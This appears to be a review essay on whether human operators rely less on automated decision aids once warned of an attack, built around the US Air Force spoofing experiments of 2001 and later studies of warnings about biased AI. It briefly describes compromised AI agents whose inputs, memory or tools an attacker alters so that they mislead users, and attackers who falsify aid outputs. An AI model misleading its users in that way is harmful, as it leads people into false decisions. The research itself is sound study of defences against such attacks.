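# Do people rely less on an automated decision aid once they know it has been attacked?

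## What is being asked, and how trust and reliance are measured

An automated decision aid gives a person an identification, alert, diagnosis or recommendation to act on. Examples include a radar display that labels aircraft as friendly or hostile and an AI agent that reads someone's email and recommends a reply. An attacker who gets into such a system can make its outputs false without changing how the screen looks. Since around 2000, researchers have run experiments on what people do when they know or have reason to suspect that this has happened. The results conflict on whether people then rely on the aid less.

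*The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust* (Fields, 2001), a master's thesis at the US Air Force's graduate school, reports an early experiment in which operators of airborne warning and control aircraft (AWACS) took part in a simulated air battle. Each operator steered unmanned combat aircraft towards incoming planes. Once a plane came within sensor range, the computer labelled it, and the operator could fire on any plane labelled hostile without further checks. Five minutes in, a message appeared on every screen reporting that someone had tried to attack the network. About ten seconds later, two new planes appeared. In two of the four experimental groups, the computer labelled the friendly plane hostile and the hostile plane friendly. Operators who doubted a label could ask a simulated AWACS crew to confirm the plane's identity, but this took time, and the briefing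 had described enemy aircraft on their way with weapons of mass destruction.

### How an attack differs from an ordinary error

Every decision aid makes mistakes. A corrupted output is one that an attacker has made false or misleading. The false aircraft labels are an example of spoofing, which means feeding a system false signals or data that look real. On the screen, a corrupted output may look identical to an ordinary mistake, but somebody chose it. An attacker can wait until a wrong label will do the most damage, whereas ordinary faults occur at important and unimportant moments alike.

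*Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making* (Llinas, Drury and colleagues, 1998) describes a standard military tactic in which an attacker lets the enemy succeed with certain cues often enough to keep attending to them, then makes the cues wrong.

This makes past accuracy a poor guide. Let *e* be the aid's ordinary error rate, which an operator can learn from experience, and let *a* be the chance that an attacker has altered the current output. The chance that this output is false is *a* + (1 − *a*)*e*. If *e* is 1 per cent and *a* is 20 per cent, that chance is 20.8 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from *a*, and if the attack began a minute ago, the operator can learn nothing about *a* from a thousand correct labels last week.

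Fields's operators faced an unusually clear case of the problem. He had told them that the aid's sensors and processing were 100 per cent accurate, but that its data crossed an unclassified network open to attack. An operator could therefore think very highly of the machine and still have good reason to doubt the label.

### Warning, corruption and feedback

An experimenter can vary the warning people get, the outputs the aid shows them, and the feedback that later reveals which outputs were false. These three are easy to confuse because they often occur together in a real attack.

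A general warning tells people that the aid may be under attack or wrong but not which outputs are affected, while a specific warning is attached to a particular output. The message in Fields's experiment was general, since it told the operator about an attempted attack but not which aircraft, if any, had the wrong label. Experimenters choose separately whether to corrupt the outputs, so they can warn people of an attack that never happens or alter outputs without warning anyone.

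All of Fields's operators received the warning, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect. It compares operators who saw false labels after the warning with operators who did not, and the groups also differed in how effective they believed the network's defenders were.

The operators also received different feedback depending on what they did. Those who shot down the spoofed friendly plane heard an alarm and had to close a window reporting the loss, while those who checked first learned the plane's identity without an alarm. The strongest feedback therefore went to the people who had relied on the aid most, and any change in their later behaviour combines a reaction to the attack with a reaction to having just killed their own side in the simulation. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, a study of advice from an AI system that nobody had attacked, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) did not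 tell participants after each decision whether it was correct, to avoid shifting their trust.

Many studies vary only one of the three. If reliance drops after feedback, people may only have learned that the aid makes mistakes, as they would if a sensor were broken. A drop after a warning alone is better evidence that knowing about an attack changes behaviour.

### Trust, suspicion, verification and reliance

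In everyday speech, people use "trust" for both what they feel and what they do. Here, trust means a person's attitude to the aid, and reliance means what the person does with its output, such as following it without a check. Fields and some others call reliance "trusting behaviour", which can confuse the two.

The distinction between trust and reliance follows Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the aid shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the aid, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an aid but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Trust therefore "guides,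 but does not completely determine, reliance". Lee and See also use the term misuse for relying on automation when one should not, and disuse for rejecting automation that would have helped.

A rival definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention rather than an attitude. The conference paper *Trust Us* connects the two definitions by describing the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. If that is right, a warning could raise the perceived risk and change what someone does without changing their opinion of the aid.

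Suspicion is the unconfirmed belief that an output may have been deliberately falsified. Verification is checking an output against another source before acting on it. Either can occur without the other, since some people check every output from habit, and a suspicious operator managing six aircraft may be too busy to check any.

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and the most popular one came out of Air Force work on information warfare. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) asked 120 people how closely each of 96 words related to trust or distrust, and had 30 people judge how similar 30 of the words were to one another. They turned clusters of similar words into the questionnaire's twelve statements, which users score from 1 to 7. The statements include "I am confident in the system" and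 "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs".

That second statement seems well suited to studying attacks, but the scale's total score can obscure people's answers to it. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because ratings of the two were strongly negatively correlated (about −0.95). Someone who thinks the aid excellent but hacked may therefore get much the same total as someone who thinks it mediocre but safe. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) also judged parts of the statistical analysis behind the scale non-standard, and Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, investigated whether the survey itself biases responses.

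Most studies give the trust questionnaire only once, at the end of the experiment, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out. A single final score cannot separate trust before an attack from trust after it. The 2021 study instead followed 75 people through 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid, and found that the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

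Jian and colleagues expected trust ratings and reliance to fall together as an aid got worse, and proposed testing this to validate their scale. Later evidence suggests that the link is weak. Among the 298 people who completed the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, reported trust and the rate of agreement with the AI's advice had a correlation of 0.25, so they shared about 6 per cent of their variance. Participants who knew little about the subject reported less trust in the advice than those who knew more, but relied on it just as much. The experiment involved no attacker, but there is no obvious reason why an attack would strengthen the link. Recent AI research also measures scepticism, verification and reliance separately.

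### What to count as reliance

If questionnaires are a weak guide to behaviour, researchers can record the behaviour instead. They can do this in several ways, all of which can give misleading results.

*Agreement with the aid* is the easiest measure to collect, but it can overstate reliance. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, and they agreed with the AI's prediction 73 per cent of the time. About half of them had to give their own answer before they saw the prediction, and when the prediction contradicted that answer, they switched only 35 per cent of the time. Much of the agreement came from participants and the AI reaching the same view independently. The switching rate is a better measure of reliance, but collecting it can alter the behaviour being measured, since participants who had to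 answer first accepted more of the AI's wrong advice.

*Requests for a second source* are the closest measure of verification. Fields counted how often each operator asked the AWACS crew to confirm an identity, and took few requests as a sign of high reliance. But some operators told him after the session that they had been too busy to ask or had forgotten they could, so a low count can reflect overload or forgetting as well as trust.

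In a second experiment, Fields replaced the option of asking with *confidence ratings*. Before each attack, operators had to rate their confidence in the aircraft's identity from 1 to 5. This gives a finer measure, and a busy operator cannot skip it. But the rating may not match what the operator does, since someone can enter a 2 and fire anyway. Points in the game also depended on the rating, so it may have reflected appetite for risk as well as belief. An operator who doubted a label enough to hold fire might also leave no rating.

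*Switching the aid off* is the crudest measure of reliance. Lee and See note that treating reliance as on or off is a simplification, since it is usually a matter of degree. People can leave an aid running and ignore it, or switch it off because they are confident in their own skill, not because of an attack. Once it is off, they get no more evidence about it. Llinas and colleagues similarly observe that if people always override the aid in hard cases, there are no data for judging whether it deserves trust.

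### Detection rate and false alarms

All four measures track how much people rely on the aid, but none of them alone shows whether people doubt the right outputs. To show that, a study also needs the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of corrupted outputs that the person identifies as corrupted. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the person wrongly treats as corrupted.

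Suppose an aid produces 100 outputs, of which an attacker has corrupted 10. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Operator | Corrupted outputs flagged (of 10) | Sound outputs flagged (of 90) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3 | 9 | 30% | 10% | 3 of 12 |
| Warned, doubts everything more | 8 | 48 | 80% | 53% | 8 of 56 |
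| Warned, tells true from false better | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% | 8 of 17 |

A study that published only detection rates would report the same success for both warned operators. Yet the one who doubts everything more rejects over half of the aid's correct outputs and is no better than the unwarned operator at telling false outputs from true ones. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such problems, measures this ability as *d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The unwarned operator and the warned operator with blanket doubt both have a *d′* of 0.76, because the latter has only become more willing to call an output suspect. The operator in the last row has a *d′* of 2.12.

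Verification complicates the scoring. Someone who asks for a second source on a sound output and acts on it once it is confirmed has lost time but has not rejected it, so it would be unfair to count this as a false alarm. Doubting every output may even be sensible when checking takes little time or effort, but even a short delay matters when an enemy aircraft is a minute away.

### Where the question came from

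The first people to study this worked for the military. Llinas and colleagues drew on a 1996 draft of US Air Force doctrine on information warfare, which named two possible benefits of tampering with an enemy's data. False information could distort the decisions of the enemy's leaders, or it could destroy their confidence in their own systems and drive them back to less technical means. So an attacker can gain from either too much reliance or too little. The Air Force also had reason to worry about its own systems. Fields cites a test in which its Information Warfare Center broke into 46 per cent of the networks it tried and took total control of 28 per cent of the systems.

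Llinas and his colleagues at the State University of New York at Buffalo were analysing an aid that combines reports from many sensors into one estimate of the situation and the threat. They found research on trust in machines that fail, but none of it covered machines that an enemy had compromised. The trust questionnaire came from the same contract. *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000) then reported an experiment on whether the cause of a failure matters, and Fields's thesis came a year later.

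Work since then has produced four findings that are hard to reconcile. In the Air Force experiments of 2001, attacks had no detectable effect on how much operators relied on the aid. In studies of altered data and biased advice, warnings helped people resist false outputs. Pilots and other operators under simulated attack have sometimes stopped using the aid altogether. With compromised agents (AI agents whose inputs, memory or tools an attacker has altered so that they mislead their users), a warning can reassure people when it should make them more cautious.

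## The case that reliance does not change: the US Air Force experiments of 2001

The plainest statement of this position is in the abstract of Fields's thesis, where he wrote that information warfare attacks "have no effect on trusting behavior", by which he meant reliance. He had predicted that the attacks would reduce it. In 2003, he published a conference paper under the same title with Gregg Gunsch and David Biros, his thesis supervisor. The claim rests on two experiments with a total of 93 participants.

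### The first experiment

In June 2000, Fields recruited 56 AWACS operators at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma and told them they were helping to evaluate a new system for controlling unmanned combat aircraft. They ranged from junior enlisted personnel to field-grade officers. They came in groups of four, trained for about an hour, and then each defended one quarter of the airspace around a Saudi Arabian city against Iraqi aircraft.

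The briefing gave the operators good reason to expect tampering. It described an enemy who could enter a computer network and alter tactical information as it arrived, and the experimenters added that the simulation might include such an attack. But the rules of engagement encouraged operators to fire even when they were unsure of an aircraft's identity. They could fire on any suspected hostile aircraft and were told to treat unidentified ones as hostile.

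Fields varied the reputation of the Network Security Force, a fictional unit that protected the network, and whether there was an attack. He told about half of the operators that the unit was 90 per cent effective at detecting and defeating attacks, and the rest that it was 60 per cent effective. Half of the operators saw the two labels swapped by the attack, and half saw only correct labels.

The warning that everyone received also carried a reassurance: the Network Security Force believed it had "neutralized the threat".

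Participants lost 5 points for asking the AWACS crew to confirm a label, which counted as not relying on the computer. They earned 10 points for destroying a hostile plane, lost 100 for destroying a friendly one, and lost between 1 and 3 points for each second a hostile plane was inside the protected zone.

Fields had meant to analyse the number of requests, but so many operators made none that he analysed only whether each operator had made any. He does not report how many did, but his summary statistics imply that 36 of the 55 operators in the analysis never asked. He used a regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of asking, and found no significant effect of the false labels.

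In Fields's check of whether operators had noticed the attack, twenty shot down the friendly plane that the computer had labelled hostile. Three suspected the label, and all three asked the AWACS crew and learned the plane's true identity. Fields describes no separate measure of suspicion, so he may have identified the three by their requests. If so, everyone who suspected the label checked it by definition, and the count can't show whether suspicion reliably led to verification. His schedule also implies that 27 or 28 operators saw false labels, so four or five are missing from this count. He doesn't report how many operators let through the hostile plane labelled friendly.

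### The second experiment

Overload and forgetting may have kept the number of requests down, so Fields designed a second experiment with a lighter workload and a different measure. It had 23 aircraft instead of 48, and participants in a pilot study said they were comfortable with the pace.

The 38 participants were Air Force officers, from second lieutenants to colonels, in several career fields. In the experiment, they commanded fixed radar and missile sites defending Taiwan. For each aircraft, they compared the symbol on the map with automated messages from the radar sites, decided whether it was hostile, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before firing.

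Fields also tried to make the attack feel more real. He introduced two people as the network's attacker and defender, then sent them into the next room, supposedly to fight over the network. They did nothing further, and the computer ran a script. He told some participants that the defender was 97 per cent effective and others that the defender was 57 per cent effective. Nearly all participants said afterwards that they had believed the contest was real.

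About five minutes in, everyone received a message that the defender had detected a network attack. This time the message did not say that anyone had stopped the attack. Half of the participants then encountered four friendly planes that appeared as hostile both on the map and in the radar messages. They could not detect the deception by comparing the two sources, and they had no AWACS crew to ask. They could discover a false label only by firing and setting off the alarm.

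The results of both experiments appear below. In the first, a positive coefficient means more requests for confirmation, and so less reliance. In the second, a positive coefficient means higher confidence, and so more reliance. The *p*-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the factor had no effect.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 55 AWACS operators | 38 officers |
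| False labels | Two or none | Four or none |
| Measure of reliance | Whether the operator ever asked for confirmation | Mean confidence rating |
| Effect of false labels | −9.455 (*p* = .822) | .007 (*p* = .965) |
| Effect of a more effective defender | .127 (*p* = .881) | −.282 (*p* = .077) |
| Effect of trust in computers in military operations | −1.084 (*p* = .069) | .353 (*p* = .076) |
| Effect of trust in computers generally | −.574 (*p* = .401) | .060 (*p* = .761) |

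Trust in computers used in military operations, which Fields calls situational trust, was the only kind that predicted reliance in the expected direction in both experiments. In the first experiment, the odds of asking for confirmation were about two-thirds lower for each extra point on the five-point scale of situational trust. Neither experiment's result for situational trust reached the usual .05 threshold for significance, and Fields calls both marginally significant. General trust in computers did not predict reliance, although people who scored high on one kind of trust tended to score high on the other.

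The surveys used for these figures measured trust before the attack. In the first experiment, operators also filled in a survey afterwards, but Fields does not report how the two compare. His results therefore do not show whether the attack lowered trust without changing reliance.

### Why the result deserves attention

Careless participants or a weak warning seem unlikely to explain these results. The participants were military personnel, and the first group did this kind of work for a living. They knew that the network was vulnerable and that the enemy specialised in altering data. At least 20 operators still fired without checking, even though a warning had arrived seconds before the false labels.

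The second experiment removed overload, the most obvious reason people might have failed to adjust, and strengthened the attack. It used different people and a different measure, and the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. On this reading, people under time pressure keep using the information in front of them, even when they have proof of tampering, because they have nothing better.

If people rely on a decision aid just as much after learning it has been attacked, warning them achieves little, and the defence has to come from the machine or from a rule that forces a second check. Whether the experiments support such a strong conclusion depends on what they compared and how small a change they could have detected.

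### Two groups in nearly the same position

Because everyone received the warning, the experiments could not isolate its effect. When the first mislabelled plane appeared, people with false labels also had the same information as people with correct ones, since they had read the same message and the label gave no sign of being wrong. The groups could differ only after someone fired and heard the alarm, or asked and learned the truth. The experiments therefore tested only whether *discovering* a false label changed reliance for the rest of the session.

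This limits what we can conclude from the 20 destroyed aircraft. Most operators were still willing to fire on a false label after a general warning, but the warning may have had some effect. The three operators who checked may have done so only because of it.

The groups may also have influenced each other. In the first experiment, four operators sat in one room, separated by partitions but able to hear one another. Fields scheduled two people with false labels and two with correct labels for every session. He does not mention headphones. If the alarm carried across the room, operators with correct labels could have heard their neighbours' alarms go off shortly after a warning of an attack. That would have made them more cautious too, shrinking any difference between the groups.

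Two features of the first experiment also encouraged everyone to keep relying on the aid. One was the assurance that the threat was over, which an operator could reasonably take as permission to carry on. The other was the 5-point penalty for asking. Destroying a friendly plane lost 100 points, so on points alone asking was worthwhile whenever the chance of a false label exceeded 5 per cent. But asking also took time, and an operator handling several aircraft could lose far more than 5 points while waiting. Neither feature was present in the second experiment, so they cannot explain both results.

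### A doubtful zero in the first experiment

In the first experiment, the estimated effect of the attack is −9.455, with a standard error of about 42. The estimate is too uncertain to be meaningful. Taken literally, it would mean that the false labels cut the odds of asking by a factor of nearly 13,000. Estimates like this usually arise when everybody or nobody in one of the groups asked. The best-fitting coefficient is then infinite, so the software stops at an arbitrary large number and the standard error becomes enormous. Because the *p*-value comes from comparing the estimate with its standard error, it provides almost no evidence that the attack had no effect.

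Other figures from the same analysis suggest that there was an effect of some kind. Fields reports a Cox and Snell *R*² of .323, which measures how much better the model fits with its predictors than without them. From this it is possible to recover the test statistic for all the predictors together:

χ² = −55 × ln(1 − .323) ≈ 21.5

With four or five predictors, chance would produce a value this large less than once in a thousand experiments. Judging by their individual tests, the two kinds of trust account for perhaps 6 of the 21.5, and the defender's effectiveness for almost nothing. Most of the rest probably comes from the attack, or from an interaction between the attack and the defender's effectiveness. A footnote to Fields's table lists such an interaction, but the table has no row for it.

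The negative sign suggests that operators who saw false labels asked less often, at least under one description of the defender, which is the reverse of what Fields predicted. This would fit the other counts, since 19 operators asked at some point but only three of them definitely came from the groups with false labels. It is hard to see why an attack would have this effect, and the thesis does not include the individual records, which could overturn the reconstruction. Even so, the first experiment is poor evidence that the attack made no difference.

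The thesis contains other inconsistencies. Fields gives the *p*-value for the attack as .822 in the table and .882 in the text, a difference that does not affect the conclusion. For the second experiment, he reports that "20 of 20" people who destroyed a mislabelled plane acknowledged the alarm, but this count may have been copied from the first experiment. The sentence is identical to one about the first experiment, and the schedule printed for the second is also a copy of the first, with the same dates and 56 participants. If the count is correct, practically all of the 20 or so people who saw false labels fired on at least one friendly aircraft.

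The final chapter's numbers for the second experiment also differ from those in the results chapter. The *p*-value for general trust changes from .761 to .307, the coefficient for situational trust from .353 to .309, and the coefficient for the defender from −.282 to −.406. The final chapter's figures appear to come from the wrong columns of the same statistical output. A *t*-value of .307 corresponds to a *p*-value of .761, and .309 and −.406 are consistent with the same coefficients expressed in points on the original scales.

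### How large a drop the second experiment could miss

The second experiment offers a cleaner estimate, but from a small sample. Suppose 19 people saw false labels and 19 did not. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the true difference must be about

*d* = 2.8 × √(2/19) ≈ 0.91

standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of two values from the normal curve, 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 large. If the attack had lowered confidence by half a standard deviation, which they would call medium, an experiment of this size would have missed it about two times in three.

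If the figures in the final chapter are coefficients in the original units, people's mean ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.73, and the experiment could reliably detect only a drop of about two-thirds of a point or more on the five-point scale. The estimated effect of the attack was a rise of 0.01 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.45 points in either direction. A collapse in confidence is therefore unlikely, but a drop of 0.3 or 0.4 points is consistent with the data.

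Even this is too generous, because Fields averaged each person's ratings over the whole session. That average included ratings from the first five minutes, before the warning. It also included the rating of the first mislabelled plane, which could not show any reaction because participants entered it before firing. If half of a person's ratings came before they discovered a false label, their later ratings would have to fall by 1.3 points to lower the session average by two-thirds of a point. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the first alarm would have addressed this problem, but Fields does not report doing this.

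The first experiment had a similar problem. He does not state that he counted only requests made after the attack, so an operator who asked once in the opening minutes may have counted the same as one who began asking after shooting down a friendly plane. The measure was also coarse. If 35 per cent of operators with correct labels asked for confirmation, about 72 per cent of those with false labels would have had to ask to give the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

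### What the scoring rewarded

Participants in the second experiment earned or lost points according to their stated confidence:

| Confidence rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying an enemy plane | +20 | +40 | +70 | +110 | +160 |
| Destroying a friendly plane | −40 | −90 | −160 | −250 | −500 |

Fields suspected that some people ignored his instruction to treat the simulation as real and chose whichever rating would maximise their score. He thought this might explain why the attack had no visible effect, but he did not work out what someone trying to maximise their score would do.

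Let *p* be the probability that a plane labelled hostile is really friendly. Raising the rating from 4 to 5 gains another 50 points if the plane is hostile and loses another 250 if it is friendly. The best rating is therefore 5 when 50(1 − *p*) is greater than 250*p*, which means when *p* is below one in six. It is 4 when *p* is between one in six and three in ten, and 1 when *p* is between three in ten and one in three, so 2 and 3 are never the best ratings. Above one in three, the participant does better not to fire, ignoring the points lost while the plane remains in the airspace.

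A participant trying to score the most points could therefore go from trusting every label to thinking that 15 per cent were false and still be right to enter 5, so their suspicion would grow without changing the measure of reliance. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, as Fields had expected from the scoring. This makes differences between people harder to see and the average rating a poor measure of moderate doubt.

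His other explanation was self-confidence, which earlier research had found affects whether people use automation. He suggested that participants who felt able to spot false information after their training might have carried on as before. He had not measured self-confidence, so he could not test this. If he was right, their confidence was misplaced, because the displays gave no clue as to which labels were false.

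Fields also acknowledged that two hours was too short for some people to master an unfamiliar simulator, and that most of the second group did not work in command and control. People still learning the controls may have had little attention left to consider whether the network was secure. Near the end of the thesis, he describes his main result as a "failure to prove" that information warfare affects behaviour, which is more accurate than the wording of the abstract.

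### Lower confidence behind a better defender

In the second experiment, the attack did not visibly change people's confidence, but the description of the defender may have changed it. People told that the defender was 97 per cent effective gave lower ratings than those told it was 57 per cent effective. The difference was about 0.4 points, if the figure in the final chapter is in the original units. Fields had expected good protection to make people rely on the aid more.

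His explanation was that people who believe the network is well defended are more shaken when a false label gets through. That is plausible, but if it is right, a drop should appear mainly among people who saw false labels. Testing this required checking whether the defender's reputation mattered more in the attacked groups than in the others, and he reports no such test for this experiment.

The defender was also the source of the warning, which suggests another possible explanation. A report of an attack on the network is more believable from a defender who detects 97 per cent of attacks than from one who detects 57 per cent, so the first group may have taken the warning more seriously. In that case, the defender's reputation unintentionally affected how much people believed the warning, and those with more reason to believe it became less confident in the labels. This would be the only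 sign in either experiment that the warning reduced reliance.

The evidence for either explanation is weak. The *p*-value was .077, and the first experiment found nothing similar, although the abstract reports the effect for both experiments. Fields also accidentally left out of the second experiment the question that checked whether participants remembered how effective the defender was supposed to be. In the first experiment, 44 of the 45 operators who answered that question got it right.

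### A follow-up that varied the warning

A year later, Daly, a student at the same institute who also worked under Biros, ran an experiment that did vary the warning (*Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, 2002). Daly put 40 officers and officer cadets in charge of simulated aircraft. An automated aid recommended which aircraft to send against which threat. Participants could accept a recommendation with one click or direct the aircraft themselves, which took at least three.

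Half of the participants read in their briefing that an information warfare attack had temporarily disabled the system, and that it was working again but the reliability of its recommendations was in question. The other half read a similar briefing that did not mention an attack. Daly did not corrupt the recommendations for either group, since his computers were not powerful enough to alter information during the simulation.

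Participants who had read about the attack accepted far fewer recommendations. When they had few aircraft to manage, they accepted 42 per cent, against 82 per cent among those who had not read about it. With more aircraft, the figures were 62 and 84 per cent. Trust also fell, from almost 5 to about 3.5 on a six-point scale. Daly noted that this contradicted Fields's result, and suggested that the operators in the earlier experiment had been too busy to check.

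Workload cannot be the whole explanation, because Fields reduced it in his second experiment and still found no effect. A more important difference is that Daly compared people who had received a warning with people who had not, while Fields compared two groups that had both received one. The warnings also differed in content. Daly told participants outright that the recommendations might be unreliable, and they may have reacted to that without caring much whether the cause was an enemy or a broken part. Because every recommendation in Daly's experiment was sound, it could show only how much less people relied on the aid, not whether they would have rejected false recommendations and accepted sound ones.

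## The case that warnings help: studies of altered data and biased advice

Daly's warning made people rely less on the aid. To learn whether a warning also helps them, an experiment has to include false outputs and measure how often people reject them. Researchers have since done this with altered records, wrong AI recommendations and faked medical images. In some of these experiments, a warning of one or two sentences roughly halved people's acceptance of false outputs.

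### Professionals working with manipulated data

David Biros, who supervised both Fields and Daly, had already studied the question outside the simulator. *Inducing Sensitivity to Deception in Order to Improve Decision Making Performance* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2002) describes a field experiment on professionals who made decisions using data from a computer system. The researchers had planted errors in some of the data. They compared traditional classroom training, a warning that the data might be of poor quality, and the same warning combined with just-in-time training, which people receive at the moment they need it.

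Classroom training had no effect on detection or false alarms. The warning raised detection, and adding just-in-time training to it raised detection further but also led people to reject more of the sound data. Biros and his colleagues report this increase in false alarms only for the combination, which suggests that the warning alone made people better at telling altered data from sound data, not just more suspicious.

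People who detected more of the altered data completed their task more accurately, though they spent longer on each problem. People who raised more false alarms were less accurate, so a warning that made everyone doubt all the data could have had no overall benefit.

The benefit was also limited. *Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2005), a later account of the experiment for managers, adds that even the participants who were best at detecting manipulated data found only 25 per cent of it. The researchers concluded that an organisation needs strong defences around its network as well as alert staff.

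### Training people to find altered reports

In *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection*, Autrey (2001), another of Biros's students, tested whether better training could raise the detection rate. She used the same simulator as Fields and modified versions of his scenarios. In two 20-minute sessions, 32 students at the Air Force's graduate school defended an airspace. They identified aircraft from radar data and from reports sent over a network, and pressed a button whenever they found a discrepancy. Autrey told all of them that an enemy might manipulate the information, so her experiment measures what training adds to a general warning.

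Between the two sessions, she taught some participants to look for contradictions between a radar and the network report about the same aircraft, and others to check that each aircraft had produced between one and three messages, as it should have. A third group learned both methods, and a control group learned neither.

| Training between sessions | People | Discrepancies found before | Discrepancies found after |
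|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 9 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Number of messages | 8 | 19.5% | 28.0% |
| Both | 7 | 21.6% | 17.3% |
| None | 8 | 15.6% | 23.2% |

No group improved significantly. In the second session, the control group did better than the nine people trained to look for contradictions, and Autrey suggested that the training had overloaded them. But those nine had found the same small share of discrepancies before the training as after it, so it is more likely that they were weaker at the task from the start.

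The groups were too small to show a moderate benefit. With eight people in each group and the spread of scores that Autrey reports, training would have had to raise detection by about

2.8 × 13 × √(2/8) ≈ 18

percentage points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing. That would have nearly doubled the control group's rate.

The study also had practical problems. The simulator gave no response when participants reported a discrepancy, so some concluded that the button was broken and stopped pressing it. Others ignored the reports and detected hostile aircraft by watching their score, which fell for every second that one was in the airspace. Participants answered only a little over half of the questions about the training correctly.

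Autrey's experiment is therefore weak evidence of what good training could achieve. Its more useful result is that people overall found only about 19 per cent of the discrepancies in the second session, or three out of 16. They knew that an enemy might alter the data, had a button for reporting it, and could have found every discrepancy by comparing or counting messages. Confusion about the button may explain some of the misses, but busy people can evidently overlook altered data in plain view.

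Training has worked better against lies told by people. Biros and George later joined a five-year Air Force project that ran 27 experiments with 3,380 participants. Burgoon, Nunamaker and colleagues (2007) found in *Detecting Deception in the Military Infosphere* that the project's training programme improved people's judgements of deception. However, the project concentrated on clues in a liar's language, voice and movements, and an altered number in a database comes with no voice or movements to study.

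### Warnings about a biased AI

The clearest recent evidence that warnings help comes from Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. They asked participants to imagine being clinicians diagnosing a fictional disease from tissue samples. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI system displayed its recommendation above each sample.

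The AI was wrong on 10 of the first 60 samples. It misjudged every sample with a 60/40 split between the two colours and classified the rest correctly. The researchers then told participants that the AI was disconnected, and gave them 25 more samples to classify alone. Five of these had the same 60/40 split, and errors on them would show whether people kept applying the AI's bias.

The warnings appeared once, before the first of the 60 samples. In the first experiment, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", a second read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The second and third experiments used a more general warning. All participants who worked with the AI read that such systems can help to reduce human error, and the warned group also read that the systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment added a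 group that worked without the AI.

The table shows the share of errors on the kind of sample the AI misjudged. It leaves out the group told that 80 per cent of recommendations were correct.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the experiment | 175 students | 198 people online | 243 people online |
| Type of warning | 20% error rate | General | General |
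| With the AI: warned | 13% | 17% | 32% |
| With the AI: not warned | 29% | 30% | 35% |
| After the AI: warned | 7% | 14% | 15% |
| After the AI: not warned | 19% | 28% | 24% |
| Never had the AI | – | – | 4%, then 6% |

Warnings helped in the first two experiments. People who read one followed the AI's wrong advice about half as often, and made about half as many of the same errors after the AI was removed. They still accepted good advice. When the AI was right, participants went against it no more than about 2 per cent of the time in any group, with or without a warning. This is consistent with warned participants getting better at telling good advice from bad, rather than doubting all of it.

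The third experiment used the same general warning as the second, but the warning reduced errors by only three percentage points while the AI was on, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two experiments could be due to chance, so it makes sense to combine them. When each is weighted by its precision, the warning reduced errors by about 9 points while the AI was on (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 1 to 16) and by about 12 points after the AI was gone (5 to 18).

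In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the error rate once the AI was off was 6 per cent among people who had never used it, 15 per cent among warned participants and 24 per cent among unwarned participants. The best estimate is therefore that the warning halved the carry-over of the AI's bias. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the carry-over, noting that unwarned participants differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. But the difference between warned and unwarned participants was not significant either.

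Some of the bias also spread to cases the AI had never judged. The final phase included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the first two experiments, people who had read a warning classified these samples in the direction of the AI's bias almost as often as people who had not read one.

Vicente and Matute recommend telling users how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right, but their evidence for this is weak. Participants who read that 80 per cent of recommendations were correct made errors on 20 per cent of the samples the AI misjudged while it was on, a rate between those of the other two groups. The researchers found no significant difference between this wording and the equivalent statement of how often the AI was wrong. Any mention of accuracy may make people more careful.

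The warnings also had little effect on how much trust people reported. In the third experiment, participants rated their trust in healthcare AI from 1 to 9, averaging 6.24 with a warning and 6.31 without. People who trusted such AI more tended to accept more of its wrong advice. Still, a researcher using only a questionnaire would have seen little sign that the warning affected the decisions participants later made alone.

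### Telling people to stay sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports a weaker result from a stronger instruction. Psychologists at Paderborn University in Germany ran four experiments with 131 people in total. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to learn, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Participants first classified 216 images alone, then returned on another day to classify images with advice from a simulated AI.

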